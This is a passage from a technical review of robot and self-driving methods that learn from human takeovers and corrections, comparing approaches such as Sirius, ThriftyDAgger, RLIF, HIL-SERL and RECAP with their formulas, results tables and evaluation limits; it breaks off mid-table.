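In Intervention Weighted Regression, half of each batch still includes the seconds when the robot was getting into trouble. Sirius, which Liu and colleagues presented in 2023, leaves these seconds out. It sorts every recorded step into four classes: the original demonstrations, human interventions, the robot's normal actions, and the robot's last 15 actions before each intervention. Fifteen actions took about two seconds, the operator's average reaction time.

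Each step in class $c$ then receives the weight

$$w(c) = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}$$

where $P(c)$ is the class's share of the data and $P^*(c)$ is the share it should have in training. Liu and colleagues set $P^*$ to one half for interventions and to zero for the moments before them. Demonstrations keep their original share, and the robot's normal actions get what is left.

Suppose a log has 10,000 steps, divided as shown in the second column below. Interventions make up 10% of the data and should make up 50% of training, so each intervention step gets a weight of $0.5/0.1=5$. Each normal robot action gets $0.30/0.65\approx0.46$, and each demonstration step gets 1. The other columns show each class's share of training under the three methods.

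| Class | Steps in the log | HG-DAgger | Intervention Weighted Regression | Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 2,000 | 67% | 11% | 20% |
| Interventions | 1,000 | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| Robot, normal | 6,500 | 0% | 36% | 30% |
| Robot, just before an intervention | 500 | 0% | 3% | 0% |

Because these moments have a weight of zero, training ignores them. The policy doesn't copy the bad actions, but it doesn't learn to avoid them either, whereas under Expert Intervention Learning it would. In the brake light example, Sirius would discard the frames that are evidence against the wrong rule.

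Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks, fitting a nut over a column and hanging a tool on a hook, and two real ones, fitting gears onto shafts and packing coffee pods into a drawer. After three rounds, Sirius had the highest success rate on all four. They report that it beat the best earlier method by 8% in simulation and 27% on the real robot. The real-robot figure is less certain because it comes from one training run per method and 32 trials of each policy. In simulation, the policy got worse when they removed the special treatment of any one class, or when they set the interventions' share above or below one half.

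Liu and colleagues also tracked human workload, measured as the percentage of steps in which the person had control. It fell from round to round, and fell more with Sirius than with Intervention Weighted Regression. The policy's success rate without help also rose, which matters because a falling percentage alone can mislead. The operator still had to watch every step, so workload fell less than the percentage suggests. In the journal version, they acknowledge that this percentage doesn't fully capture workload and suggest adding a standard questionnaire on mental load.

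The Sirius results also suggest which runs to store. Liu and colleagues limited the memory to 500 runs, which was 15% of the data for the nut task and 30% for the tool task. Discarding the runs with the fewest interventions worked at least as well as keeping everything, and training converged twice as fast. Discarding the oldest, newest or random runs did not work as well.

### Learning from moments without an intervention

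Intervention Weighted Regression and Sirius copy the robot's uninterrupted actions as if each were a good example. But a person may leave the robot alone because its action is only good enough, or because stepping in is not worth the trouble. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık) directly models how people decide whether to step in. In the paper's example, a robot arm moves quickly toward a jar at the edge of a counter. People are more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because the same mistake would do more damage.

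Their model gives the probability that a person intervenes in state $s$ when the action they would take themselves is $a_h$:

$$P(\text{intervene}) = \Phi\big(Q(s,a_h) - \bar{Q}(s) - c\big)$$

$Q$ measures how good an action is, with higher values being better. $\bar{Q}(s)$ is the average value of what the person expects the robot to do, and $c$ is the effort of intervening. $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability of intervening. Suppose $c$ is 1. If the person's action is better by 2 because the jar is glass, the probability is $\Phi(1)$, or 84%. With a plastic jar and a difference of 0.5, it is 31%. If the robot would do just as well as the person, it is still 16%, which allows for some unnecessary interventions.

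Nobody has to supply $Q$. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people choose better actions more often, in such a way that

$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,a') = \ln \pi_h(a\mid s) - \ln \pi_h(a'\mid s)$$

where $\pi_h(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the person chooses action $a$. The policy in training stands in for $\pi_h$, and a second network estimates what the person expects the robot to do. Half of the training loss penalizes wrong predictions of when the person intervened, and the other half penalizes deviations from the person's corrections. A moment without an intervention therefore affects the policy without serving as an action to copy.

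The method did best or tied for best on four simulated tasks with 15 runs of data each. But the simulated people in these tests intervened according to the model's own formula, which gave the method an advantage. The other methods also lacked the complete demonstrations they normally start from. When Korkmaz and Bıyık supplied demonstrations for one task, the methods that imitate corrections became competitive.

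Two tests with real people are more informative. In the first, a robot arm had to push an eight-sided block through a matching hole, with three runs of data per round. After four rounds, the new method succeeded 80% of the time, while the other methods had hardly improved. In the second, a study with ten participants on the same task, the model predicted interventions better than an ordinary neural network trained on earlier rounds.

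The model is based only on the current moment. Korkmaz and Bıyık point out that people sometimes wait to see how a mistake develops before they step in, and the model would count that wait as satisfaction with the robot.

### Letting the robot ask for help

A person who has to watch one robot constantly can't do much else, and watching several is harder. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, let the robot request help in two kinds of states. A state is novel if the networks in an ensemble give very different outputs, much as with Kelly and colleagues' doubt. It is risky if the robot is unlikely to finish the task from there:

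$$\mathrm{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat{Q}(s,a)$$

Here $\hat{Q}$ estimates the probability of success, with a discount for successes that take longer. The second test is necessary because a bottleneck can be familiar and still difficult. The user chooses a budget, such as 1% of steps, and the method sets each threshold so that only that share of the states visited so far exceeds it. The robot takes back control when its own action would be close to the person's and the risk has dropped below the median.

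Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the person as

$$B = C\,(L + I)$$

where $C$ is the number of handovers, $L$ the time lost in each handover and $I$ the number of human actions per intervention. They compared ThriftyDAgger with HG-DAgger on a simulated task in which an arm places a ring over a cylinder. They then asked ten participants to supervise three such robots at once.

| | HG-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
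|---|---|---|
| One robot: success without help after training | 57 of 100 | 73 of 100 |
| One robot: handovers per training run | 1.49 | 0.88 |
| One robot: human actions per training run | 20.3 | 43.6 |
| Three robots: handovers per session | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| Three robots: human actions per session | 198.0 | 179.4 |
| Three robots: tasks completed per session | 5.1 | 9.2 |

With one robot, the formula gives a burden of about $1.49L+20.3$ for HG-DAgger and $0.88L+43.6$ for ThriftyDAgger, where $L$ is the number of steps a handover takes. HG-DAgger's burden is lower unless a handover takes more than about 38 steps, roughly a third of a run. But the formula leaves out time spent watching, which is HG-DAgger's main demand on the person. With three robots, ThriftyDAgger required less of the person on both counts. Participants could also play a memory game between requests, and they reported less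 frustration and mental load than with HG-DAgger.

The results don't clearly show that the robot picked better moments to learn from than a person would. ThriftyDAgger, which lets the robot decide when to ask for help, trained on about twice as many human actions per run as HG-DAgger, which leaves that decision to the person. The extra data may explain part of ThriftyDAgger's higher success rate. On a real surgical robot that threaded a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 trials, HG-DAgger in 10, and behavior cloning alone in none. The difference between the first two is too small to mean much.

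### When the robot is confidently wrong

A robot that requests help only when its networks' predictions differ won't request it when they all make the same mistake. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, give an example from a driving simulator. The car ahead suddenly turned right and the expert considered an intervention necessary, but the uncertainty estimate stayed below the threshold for a request. Later in training, the estimate triggered a request on a curve that the policy could already handle.

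The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism uses recorded differences between the robot's and the expert's actions to learn when the robot should ask for help. It scores actions in each state. In every state where the expert has acted, training pushes the score of the expert's action toward −1. If the robot's current policy would choose a clearly different action there, training pushes that action's score toward +1. A second part of the loss passes high scores back to earlier states, so that the robot can ask before it makes the mistake. The robot requests help when the score of its action is higher than in 95% of the states it has visited. As the policy becomes more like the expert, fewer actions get a high score and requests become rarer. The expert watches continuously only during the first two runs.

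Cai and colleagues gave each method 2,000 steps of the expert's attention in the driving simulator. Their policy reached its destination in 82% of tests, close to the expert's 84%. The success rate was 61% for HG-DAgger and 58% for ThriftyDAgger. The comparison with HG-DAgger depends on how one measures the burden on the expert. Steps the expert only watched counted toward the 2,000, so HG-DAgger learned from about 900 expert actions, while the new method learned from about 1,900. The comparison with ThriftyDAgger is fairer because ThriftyDAgger learned from about 2,000 expert actions.

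All the experts in these tests were neural networks, which do not get distracted. Cai and colleagues note that they did no study with people, whose demonstrations may be faulty. The experiment shows that learned requests can come at the right moments if the corrections are reliable, but it does not show how well this works with a tired operator.

Learning from past differences also doesn't help with an error that nobody has corrected yet. A car that has learned to follow the vehicle ahead through a red light may trigger neither of ThriftyDAgger's tests, and the adaptive method is unlikely to give a high score unless an expert has already stopped at a similar light. The car would then run the light without requesting help, and the log would show ordinary automated driving. If developers trained on that log with Intervention Weighted Regression or Sirius, the next policy would copy the mistake.

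Human gating at least gives an attentive person the chance to brake. A robot-gated system could also request help at random moments, as in Trinh and colleagues' CoinRun experiment, because random requests don't depend on the robot's own estimate.

### What current systems kept

Current robot models are far larger than the networks in these experiments, but they often use corrections in a simpler way than Sirius does. *SOP* (2026) describes a system in which a fleet of robots sends its experience and human interventions to a central computer that keeps training one shared VLA. Its two training methods are HG-DAgger and RECAP, which is a reinforcement learning method.

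*Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), which presents a VLA for desktop tasks, also keeps HG-DAgger's filter. The developers train only on the stretches under human control, and they add the requirement that the whole attempt ended in success. They weight all remaining samples equally, without the rebalancing that Mandlekar and colleagues found so useful.

The largest test of HG-DAgger on real robots comes from *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which used up to 96 two-armed robots. The five tasks included folding a T-shirt, assembling a stool and packing a phone with its accessories. The researchers tested every policy 120 times per task, on two robots that had supplied no training data. Corrections collected across the fleet raised the average success rate from 36.3% to 81.0%.

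More corrections did not always help. On the three harder tasks, a policy trained with corrections from a single robot could do worse than the policy it started from. The researchers suspect that the policy had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Larger fleets avoided this drop, but as they grew further, the gains leveled off on two tasks and the success rate fell again on stool assembly. One possible reason is that people could not keep up with monitoring so many robots.

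The skill of the people giving corrections may also limit how well the policies perform. Six human operators who did the same tasks by remote control had an average success rate of about 80.6%, almost exactly that of the policies trained on corrections. To improve the policies further, the researchers stopped collecting corrections and had operators only mark each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene. For each failure, the system took up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the end, searched successful attempts for similar moments, and copied the robots' actions from those moments more often. The average success rate rose to 97.3%.

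On phone packing with 16 robots, the search raised the success rate from 79.2% to 86.7%, but when the researchers copied all successful attempts equally, the rate fell to 64.2%. A robot's own actions are therefore not necessarily good training data, even when the attempt succeeds.

*HIL-UMI* (2026) reduces the time needed on a physical robot. People collect corrections with the Universal Manipulation Interface, a hand-held gripper with a camera, while software compares their movements with what the policy would have done and starts recording when the two differ strongly. On a table-clearing task, this beat HG-DAgger and took less time per recorded frame. But the person's movements, rather than the policy's, determine which situations come up, so the data is not on-policy and could miss situations that only the robot's own errors lead to.

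### What small laboratory tasks cannot show

Most of these experiments started from policies that failed often, so a few dozen corrections covered the common mistakes and a few dozen trials were enough to measure the gain. The results provide little evidence about policies that already work nearly all the time. Even if a robot succeeded in all 120 trials of the kind in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in 40 at the 95% confidence level, and a car that failed on one trip in 40 would be useless.

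The people in these studies also had an easier job than drivers do. They knew the task, expected failures, and in most cases supervised one robot for a short session. A dropped ring does no harm, so an operator can wait before intervening. Liu and colleagues used a single operator for each task and caution that the results may reflect that person's skill and tolerance for risk. In Kelly and colleagues' test, the other cars never moved, so the policy was never tested with drivers who react to it.

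These tests can also miss a wrongly learned goal, because the robots usually face the same kind of scene in testing as in training. In Hoque and colleagues' simulated task, the cylinder always stood in the same place, and the policy's inputs did not include its position. The policy can only have learned to carry the ring to a certain spot, much as the agent in CoinRun learned to run to the right-hand end of the level. It would still carry the ring to that spot if someone moved the cylinder, but none of the 100 test trials could have revealed this.

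## Robot experiments that use interventions as reward or value signals

A policy that copies corrections cannot learn a better action than the one a person showed it. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, policies trained on corrections leveled off at almost exactly the human operators' success rate. Corrections can also come too late. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Copying the braking would not teach a policy to stay out of that situation.

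Reinforcement learning tries to overcome these limits by judging actions by the reward they lead to, so the policy can become better than the person who supervised it. But someone has to define the reward, and a robot that starts out badly may practice for a long time without succeeding. Interventions can help with both problems. However, when a system learns from both corrections and its own practice, it is hard to tell which produced an improvement, and few experiments separate the two.

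### A penalty for being interrupted

RLIF stands for Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback. Its only reward is

$$r_t=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the person takes over at step } t+1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The person may then steer for a few steps before handing back control. Every step is used for training, including the person's, but the policy is not explicitly trained to imitate the person's actions.

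The penalty applies to one step, but reinforcement learning also lowers the value of the earlier steps that led to it. With a discount of 0.99 per step, an action has a value of about −0.90 if it leads to a takeover ten steps later, −0.37 if the takeover comes 100 steps later, and 0 if there is no takeover. In the braking example, this lowers the value of the fast approach to the hazard as well as the final second, so the policy can learn to slow down early even if no driver ever demonstrated it.

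This works only if people notice mistakes more reliably than they fix them, which Luo and colleagues think is true of many tasks. In their analysis, the gap between a policy trained with DAgger-style methods and the best possible policy includes the expert's own shortcomings. Under RLIF, a poor expert can slow learning, but the policy can still become optimal with enough additional data. This result requires the timing of interventions to be related to how bad the policy's actions are.

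The simulated tests covered walking, hopping and handling a pen with a robotic hand. The simulated expert had one policy for acting, which could be poor, and a separate value function for judging the robot. It usually intervened, for example with 95% probability, when the value function rated the robot's action clearly below the expert's. On average, RLIF performed two to three times as well as the best DAgger variant, and its lead grew as the experts got worse. The simulated experts were designed to meet the method's main assumption, much like the simulated people in Korkmaz and Bıyık's tests. Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot arm that learned to insert parts using camera images.

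The division between interventions and practice has little meaning in RLIF, because every policy would score zero without interventions, which can only happen while the robot practices. The assumption about timing would often fail in a car. More than half of the takeovers that Wang and Zhou recorded were planned maneuvers or unclear cases, and RLIF would penalize the driving before all of them. It would also give the best possible score to any mistake that nobody interrupted.

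*Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the same evidence without a reward. An operator supervises a VLA, and the method labels the last few actions before each intervention as undesirable. Preference optimization, a technique better known from language models, then makes desirable actions more probable and undesirable ones less probable. Sirius ignores the moments before an intervention, but in the brake light example this method would use them as evidence against the wrong rule. As in Expert Intervention Learning, the number of actions to label is a guess, and labeling too many would discourage sound driving.

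### Corrections during live practice

In RLIF the person supplies the reward. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, take the reward from the task itself and use interventions to help the robot reach it. Their system, HIL-SERL, works as follows:

1. People record 20 to 30 demonstrations of a task.
2. A classifier learns to recognize from camera images whether the task is complete. The robot gets a reward when it is, and nothing before that.
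3. The robot practices while a person watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when necessary.
4. Training runs alongside the practice. Each batch comes half from the demonstrations and half from the data collected during practice, and the robot regularly receives the updated policy.

The tasks included assembling a computer motherboard, fitting a timing belt with two arms, flipping an object in a pan and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training per task, the policies succeeded nearly every time on almost all of them. Their success rate was on average 101% higher than that of imitation learning on the same amount of human data, and the robots worked 1.8 times as fast.

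That comparison holds the human data constant, so it measures what reinforcement learning and practice added, not what the corrections added. The evidence on corrections comes from the system's predecessor, SERL, which used demonstrations but no corrections. Luo and colleagues conclude that corrections are crucial, especially on tasks that a robot can hardly learn from scratch. When the reward comes only at the end, a robot that never completes the task has no success to learn from. A person who helps it past the difficult step provides one.

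HIL-SERL also reduces a weakness of the ring task in Hoque and colleagues' experiment, where a policy could succeed by memorizing one spot. In HIL-SERL, each attempt starts with the gripper in a random position, and the policy receives the arm's position relative to that start. The target's relative position therefore changes between attempts, so the policy has to find it with the cameras and can succeed even when someone moves the object during an attempt.

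These results depend on a setting in which failures do little harm. A low-level controller limits what the arm can do when it touches something, so the policy can try random actions safely. A driving policy can't safely experiment this way on a public road.

### How RECAP scores actions

*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) presents RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies), a method developed at the robotics company Physical Intelligence to improve a large VLA that controls two arms. RECAP alternates between collecting a batch of attempts and retraining on everything collected so far. It does not need random experiments.

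People first label each attempt as a success or a failure. Each step adds a reward of −1, and the end of the attempt adds 0 for success or a large negative constant for failure. A separate network, the value function, learns to predict the total remaining reward from the camera images and the instruction. When an attempt is going well, the prediction $V(o_t)$ is roughly minus the number of steps left. It drops sharply when failure becomes likely.

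The advantage of an action measures whether the attempt then went better or worse than predicted:

$$A(o_t,a_t)=\sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'}+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

During post-training, $N$ is 50 steps, or one second. Suppose the value function predicts that making espresso will take 3,000 more steps. If it predicts 2,900 one second later, the advantage is $-50-2{,}900+3{,}000=50$, because the robot is now 50 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot instead fumbles a part and the prediction rises to 3,400, the advantage is −450.

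RECAP then turns this number into a label, generally using a threshold that counts about 40% of the robot's own data as positive. It adds the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's input. Through ordinary supervised learning, the policy learns to reproduce all the actions, good and bad, given their labels. When the robot is in use, the policy always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that went better than expected. Failed attempts remain useful because the policy learns from them what actions with a negative label look like.

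RECAP does not apply this test to human corrections and labels them all positive. It therefore applies reinforcement learning to the robot's own actions but still imitates the human ones. Amin and colleagues call the labeling rule reasonable if experts always give good corrections, but they also write that intervening disrupts the task and that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality. A clumsy or late correction counts as much as an excellent one, so learning from this part of the data still has the limit of imitation.

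Rescued attempts may also distort the value function. If an operator prevents a failure and the attempt succeeds, training links the state before the rescue with a good outcome, even though the policy might have failed from there on its own. The value function would then underestimate the harm of the action that led to that state.

### What RECAP achieved

Amin and colleagues measured throughput, or successful completions per hour, which reflects both speed and reliability. They compared the final policies with versions fine-tuned only on demonstrations.

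| Task | Attempts without corrections | Attempts with corrections | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Up by about 50% |
| Folding 11 kinds of laundry | 450 | 287 | More than doubled |
| Making a double espresso | 414 | 429 | More than doubled |
| Assembling boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | About doubled |

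The failure rate fell by about half on the varied laundry and espresso tasks. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry, which was scored on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. On the box task, throughput fell after the first round and rose only after the second.

One robot also made espresso drinks for 13 hours, another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, and a third assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. These demonstrations show that the policies were practical to use, but none included a comparison policy.

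None of the experiments tested the same task with and without corrections. Practice without corrections brought a substantial gain on the T-shirt task, but this was the easiest task, and the policy already succeeded most of the time. Amin and colleagues used no corrections there because the robot had become nearly as fast as the expert, which made it hard to intervene usefully. On the espresso task, about half of the attempts included corrections, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from them.

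They think corrections mainly fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not find by itself. They consider corrections poorly suited to subtle qualities such as speed, which the policy refines through practice. This fits the T-shirt result, where the success rate passed 90% after the first round and the second round mainly made the robot faster.

### Removing one specific failure

Developers of driving systems want to remove a known mistake without retraining everything else, and one robot test comes closer to that goal. A robot had to fold an orange T-shirt so that the collar was centered and facing up. Amin and colleagues laid the shirt out in a way that often made the original policy fail. After two rounds of RECAP with 600 attempts each, the policy succeeded 97% of the time.

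It is unclear whether corrections contributed to the 97% result. The main text describes the policy as learned entirely through reinforcement learning, without any intervention data, but the appendix lists about 1,000 autonomous attempts and 658 with corrections for the same test. The team may have collected the corrections without using them for the reported policy, but the paper does not explain the difference. The result therefore does not prove that practice alone removes a failure.

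The conditions were also favorable because someone had already noticed the mistake, written a success criterion that counted it, and found a starting position that often produced it. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 attempts and nobody knows what triggers it, 1,200 attempts would probably include no examples.

### When the same recipe helped less

In *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues (2026) adapted RECAP to a humanoid robot that moves bags of chips from a trolley to a supermarket shelf. They started with 81 demonstrations. Over two rounds, they added human corrections and 116 autonomous attempts, 75 of which failed.

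The policy succeeded in 16 of 50 trials originally, 21 after one round, and 11 after the second. The first gain could easily be chance, but the evidence for the later drop is somewhat stronger. Sala Sisó and colleagues suspect that the robot's own attempts had begun to outweigh the demonstrations, which narrowed the range of situations the policy could handle. They recommend keeping a fixed share of demonstrations in the training data. Their study did not test corrections and practice separately either.

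The value function also caused a new failure. Before the refinement, the robot could restock up to four bags in a row, but afterward it stopped after one and did not turn back to the trolley. The value function gave its highest score to a bag on the shelf, so moving back to the start counted as a step away from success and received a negative label. This differs from goal misgeneralization because the training signal itself was wrong. The average time per successful bag still improved in both rounds, so that metric alone would not have revealed the failure.

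### A fleet that learns while it works

RECAP waits for a complete batch of data before it retrains. *SOP* uses a central learner to remove most of that wait. Each robot uploads an attempt when it ends, including any human intervention, and receives new weights within seconds or tens of seconds. It installs them only between attempts, so the policy never changes during one. The learner gives each task an equal share of training. Within a task, it draws between 20% and 80% of the examples from new data, using more when the policy predicts that data poorly.

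The fleet had ten two-armed robots. Four restocked groceries, three folded laundry and three assembled boxes, all with one shared policy. After three hours of training with HG-DAgger, the success rates on the three task families were 94%, 96% and 98%, though the paper's text doesn't make clear which rate belongs to which family. SOP did better than the same training methods with ordinary batch updates, and laundry folding and box assembly later ran for more than 36 hours without getting worse. The paper reports that throughput roughly doubled, but throughput included attempts that ended in failure or a timeout as well as successes, so a policy that failed quickly could also score well.

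SOP compared new data from the robots with more demonstrations, but only on the grocery task. Adding 80 hours of demonstrations to a partly trained model raised its success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%. Three hours of SOP, on a fleet of at most four robots, raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. This result is strong evidence for learning from situations that the policy itself gets into, as the theory behind DAgger predicts. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the human corrections from that of the robots' own attempts, because both came from the same sessions.

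Four robots learned faster than one but used more total robot time. One robot needed 173.6 minutes (2.9 robot-hours) to reach a success rate of 80%, while four robots needed 71.7 minutes (4.8 robot-hours). After three hours, the policy trained on four robots had a success rate of 92.5%, compared with 80.5% for the policy trained on one.

Within SOP, HG-DAgger did better than RECAP, especially on groceries. *SOP* attributes this to the difficulty of learning a value function that covers so many objects. The comparison was not entirely even, because the value function stayed fixed while the policy changed. Still, it shows that reinforcement learning does not always use interventions better than copying them does. The result depends on how good the value estimates are.

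### Separating corrections from practice

*PACER* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest attempt to separate the sources of improvement. A robot arm had to approach five kinds of parts on a motherboard so that a fixed program could remove them, though the trials ended before the removal. PACER uses weighted supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning, but its weights act partly as a value function because an action counts for more if it brought the gripper closer to its target.

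The data came from the robot's own attempts, corrections that operators gave right after a failed attempt, and additional clean demonstrations from the normal starting position. The researchers retrained the policy several times, leaving out one source each time, and tested it on two arrangements, one slightly different from the training data and one very different.

| Training data | Mild change (50 trials) | Strong change (50 trials) | Total |
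|---|---|---|---|
| All three sources | 43 | 29 | 72 |
| Without the robot's own attempts | 36 | 14 | 50 |
| Without clean demonstrations | 34 | 1 | 35 |
| Without corrections | 13 | 0 | 13 |

Corrections mattered most, but the losses are not separate shares of the gain. They add up to 118 successes, more than the 72 there were to lose, so the sources must depend on one another, as a separate test of 100 trials shows directly. Training on corrections alone produced no successes, clean demonstrations alone produced 24, and the two together produced 54. The corrections began after the robot had gone wrong, so they did not teach it how to approach a part from the start.

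Practice probably contributed less than corrections because the starting policy was weak. It succeeded in only 55 of the 350 attempts that the researchers collected, and PACER never copies failed attempts, although it does use near misses. In Amin and colleagues' T-shirt task, the policy was already good and improved through practice alone. Together with the HIL-SERL results, this suggests that corrections matter most while a policy rarely succeeds by itself, and that practice becomes more useful once the policy succeeds often. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove this.

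*HIL-UMI* shows that value labels can also help without practice on a robot. It uses positive and negative labels like RECAP's, but trains only on data that people recorded with a hand-held gripper. It labels all newly collected human examples as positive, but only the 30% of the original demonstrations with the highest predicted progress. The method outperformed ordinary fine-tuning in four tasks, and part of the gain came from refining the network that assigns the labels.

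### Whether corrections carry over to new scenes

The tests so far mostly measure improvement on the task where people gave the corrections. In *OOPSIERECOVER*, Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) examined whether corrections also help outside the scenes where they were given. They fine-tuned a VLA on five to eight corrections per task in a kitchen simulator. This raised the success rate by 40% in the original scenes, but did not help when the objects started in different positions or when the kitchen was new.

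Their alternative leaves the VLA unchanged and stores each correction as a small program. After taking over, the operator also describes the reason in words, for example that the mug must not hit the coffee machine. A vision-language model, which processes images and text, identifies the relevant objects and writes a cost function:

$$C = G\,(C_{\text{correction}}+\lambda\, C_{\text{task}})$$

$G$ is 1 when the correction applies, such as when the mug is close to the machine, and 0 otherwise. $C_{\text{correction}}$ penalizes the mistake, $C_{\text{task}}$ penalizes a lack of progress, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The system checks the program against the recording, where the penalty for the mistake must be higher on average in the moments before the takeover than while the person had control. If the program fails, the vision-language model revises it.

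When the robot later approaches a similar situation, the VLA proposes several movements. The system predicts where each would take the objects and executes the one with the lowest cost. In simulation, this worked in the original scenes as well as in new positions and new kitchens. On a task of placing a mug in a coffee machine, the system succeeded 84% of the time with eight corrections, while fine-tuning reached 28% with at least as many. In another test, a program built from a single correction prevented a collision with the machine's steam handle in all ten new scenes, though that result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%.

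On real robots, the method averaged 61.0% progress through the stages of a task, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. When only object positions changed, however, its advantage over the unmodified VLA was not statistically clear.

None of this gain can come from practice, because the VLA did not change. The corrective movements don't explain all of it either, because the operators' explanations supplied information that the fine-tuned policy never received, and in simulation the system used the simulator's physics to predict the results of each movement. The fine-tuned policy was also a weak baseline, since it was trained on only a handful of corrections and no other data, and training on corrections alone had failed completely in PACER's test. The main comparisons changed positions and scenes but kept the task the same, so they provide little evidence about whether a correction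 on one task helps with another. *SOP* trained one policy on three task families at once, but did not test whether corrections in one family improved the others.

In driving, a stated reason for a takeover at a red light could rule out narrow lessons, such as "brake at this junction", that would also fit the recording. Bahety and colleagues caution that a program can match every recorded intervention and still miss what the person meant. Their method also depends on the VLA to propose a suitable movement. If a driving policy had learned to follow the car ahead, and every path it proposed ran the red light, there would be no safe path to select, even with a correct cost function.

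## Driving experiments that retrain on takeovers

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) tried trial-and-error learning on 250 meters of private road, because it is too dangerous on a public one. A small electric car started with an untrained policy and had to learn to stay in its lane using one camera. It was rewarded for forward speed until the safety driver took over, which ended the attempt, so the total reward was roughly the distance the car had covered without help.

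After 11 attempts totaling 15 minutes, the car drove the whole road without a takeover. A car that only drove straight needed 11 takeovers on the same road. The successful policy received a compressed version of each camera image. A policy that learned from the raw images still needed one takeover after 35 attempts.

As with RLIF, nobody had to demonstrate good driving, but the method relied on the driver taking over because of how the policy was driving. When an attempt ended only because someone else wanted to use the road, the safety driver could undo it, which restored the previous version of the policy. On ordinary roads, developers usually have to work out afterward why a driver took over.

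Kendall and colleagues acknowledged that a policy could get more reward by avoiding difficult turns, and that the signal weakens as takeovers become rarer. Wayve (2019), the company that had presented the experiment as its first technical demonstration, later trained a policy to copy human driving.

### Simulated takeovers

Most later studies start with a policy that can already drive and use takeovers to improve it. Three of them collected the takeovers in simulators. In *TakeAD* and in Gao and colleagues' study, a rule-based program called PDM-Lite took over in place of a human driver. PDM-Lite reads the exact positions of other road users from the simulator, while the policy relies on cameras. *CoReVLA* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used a human driver with a virtual reality headset.

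All three tested their policies on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 simulated routes through difficult situations. Its driving score combines how much of a route the car completes with how well it obeys the traffic rules. Its success rate is the share of routes the car completes in time without a violation.

| Study | Who took over | Driving score, before and after | Success rate, before and after |
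|---|---|---|---|
| *TakeAD* | Program | 61.82 → 71.39 | 25.35% → 40.83% |
| Gao and colleagues | Program | 84.79 → 89.72 | 64.84% → 73.73% |
| Fang and colleagues | Person | 53.26 → 72.18 | 20% → 50% |

The largest gain, reported by Fang and colleagues, is also the least certain because they tested on Dev10, a subset of the benchmark. If Dev10 has ten routes, as its name suggests, their policy went from two successes to five, which could easily be chance. They also report a lead over other systems, but most of those systems' scores come from the full benchmark.

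Unusually, the researchers collected corrections by first letting the policy drive alone. When it crashed or got stuck, they replayed the scenario with a person supervising. In one scenario, a pedestrian stepped out from behind roadside plants. The policy had accelerated because the road looked empty, whereas the person slowed down as soon as the view became poor. A correction this early teaches the policy to avoid danger as well as escape it. But because the scenario had already gone wrong once, the person had more reason to expect trouble than a driver on the road does.

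In *TakeAD*, the program takes over for two seconds when it expects a collision or when its steering differs strongly from the policy's. Each round of training has two stages. The policy first imitates the original demonstrations and all takeovers collected so far. Preference optimization then uses the newest takeovers, with this loss (apart from a constant):

$$L=-\ln\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\ln\pi(a^E\mid o)-\ln\pi(a^P\mid o)\big]-\gamma\Big)$$

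Here $a^E$ is the program's action and $a^P$ is the policy's most probable action. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.1. If the program brakes when the policy gives braking a probability of 10% and driving on 60%, the loss is 0.84. It falls to 0.74 if training brings both probabilities to 30%. Imitation alone would not directly lower the probability of the action that the program overrode.

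After one round, imitation alone raised the driving score from 61.82 to 63.64, preference optimization alone raised it to 63.44, and both together raised it to 65.85. More than half of the final gain came from later rounds, in which the improved policy made new mistakes and the program corrected them, as DAgger's reasoning predicts. The policy's open-loop error meanwhile rose slightly, from 0.87 to 0.91 meters, so comparing the policy with recordings would not have shown the improvement.

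The gains stopped after the fourth round. *TakeAD* attributes this to the original model, which detects traffic lights as objects but doesn't explicitly recognize whether they are red or green. Such a policy can learn little from more takeovers at red lights. Before any takeover training, a hand-written rule that pressed the accelerator whenever the car had stood still for 2.5 seconds with no vehicle ahead had raised the driving score by 5.5 points, compared with 9.6 for all the takeover training.

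### Learning from the seconds before a takeover

Gao and colleagues retrained their VLA for one round, adding one component at a time, to test how much the moments before a takeover contribute. The last column shows the average time-to-collision with road users ahead.

| Training | Driving score | Success rate | Time-to-collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original VLA | 84.79 | 64.84% | 7.23 s |
| With takeovers | 86.22 | 68.52% | 7.56 s |
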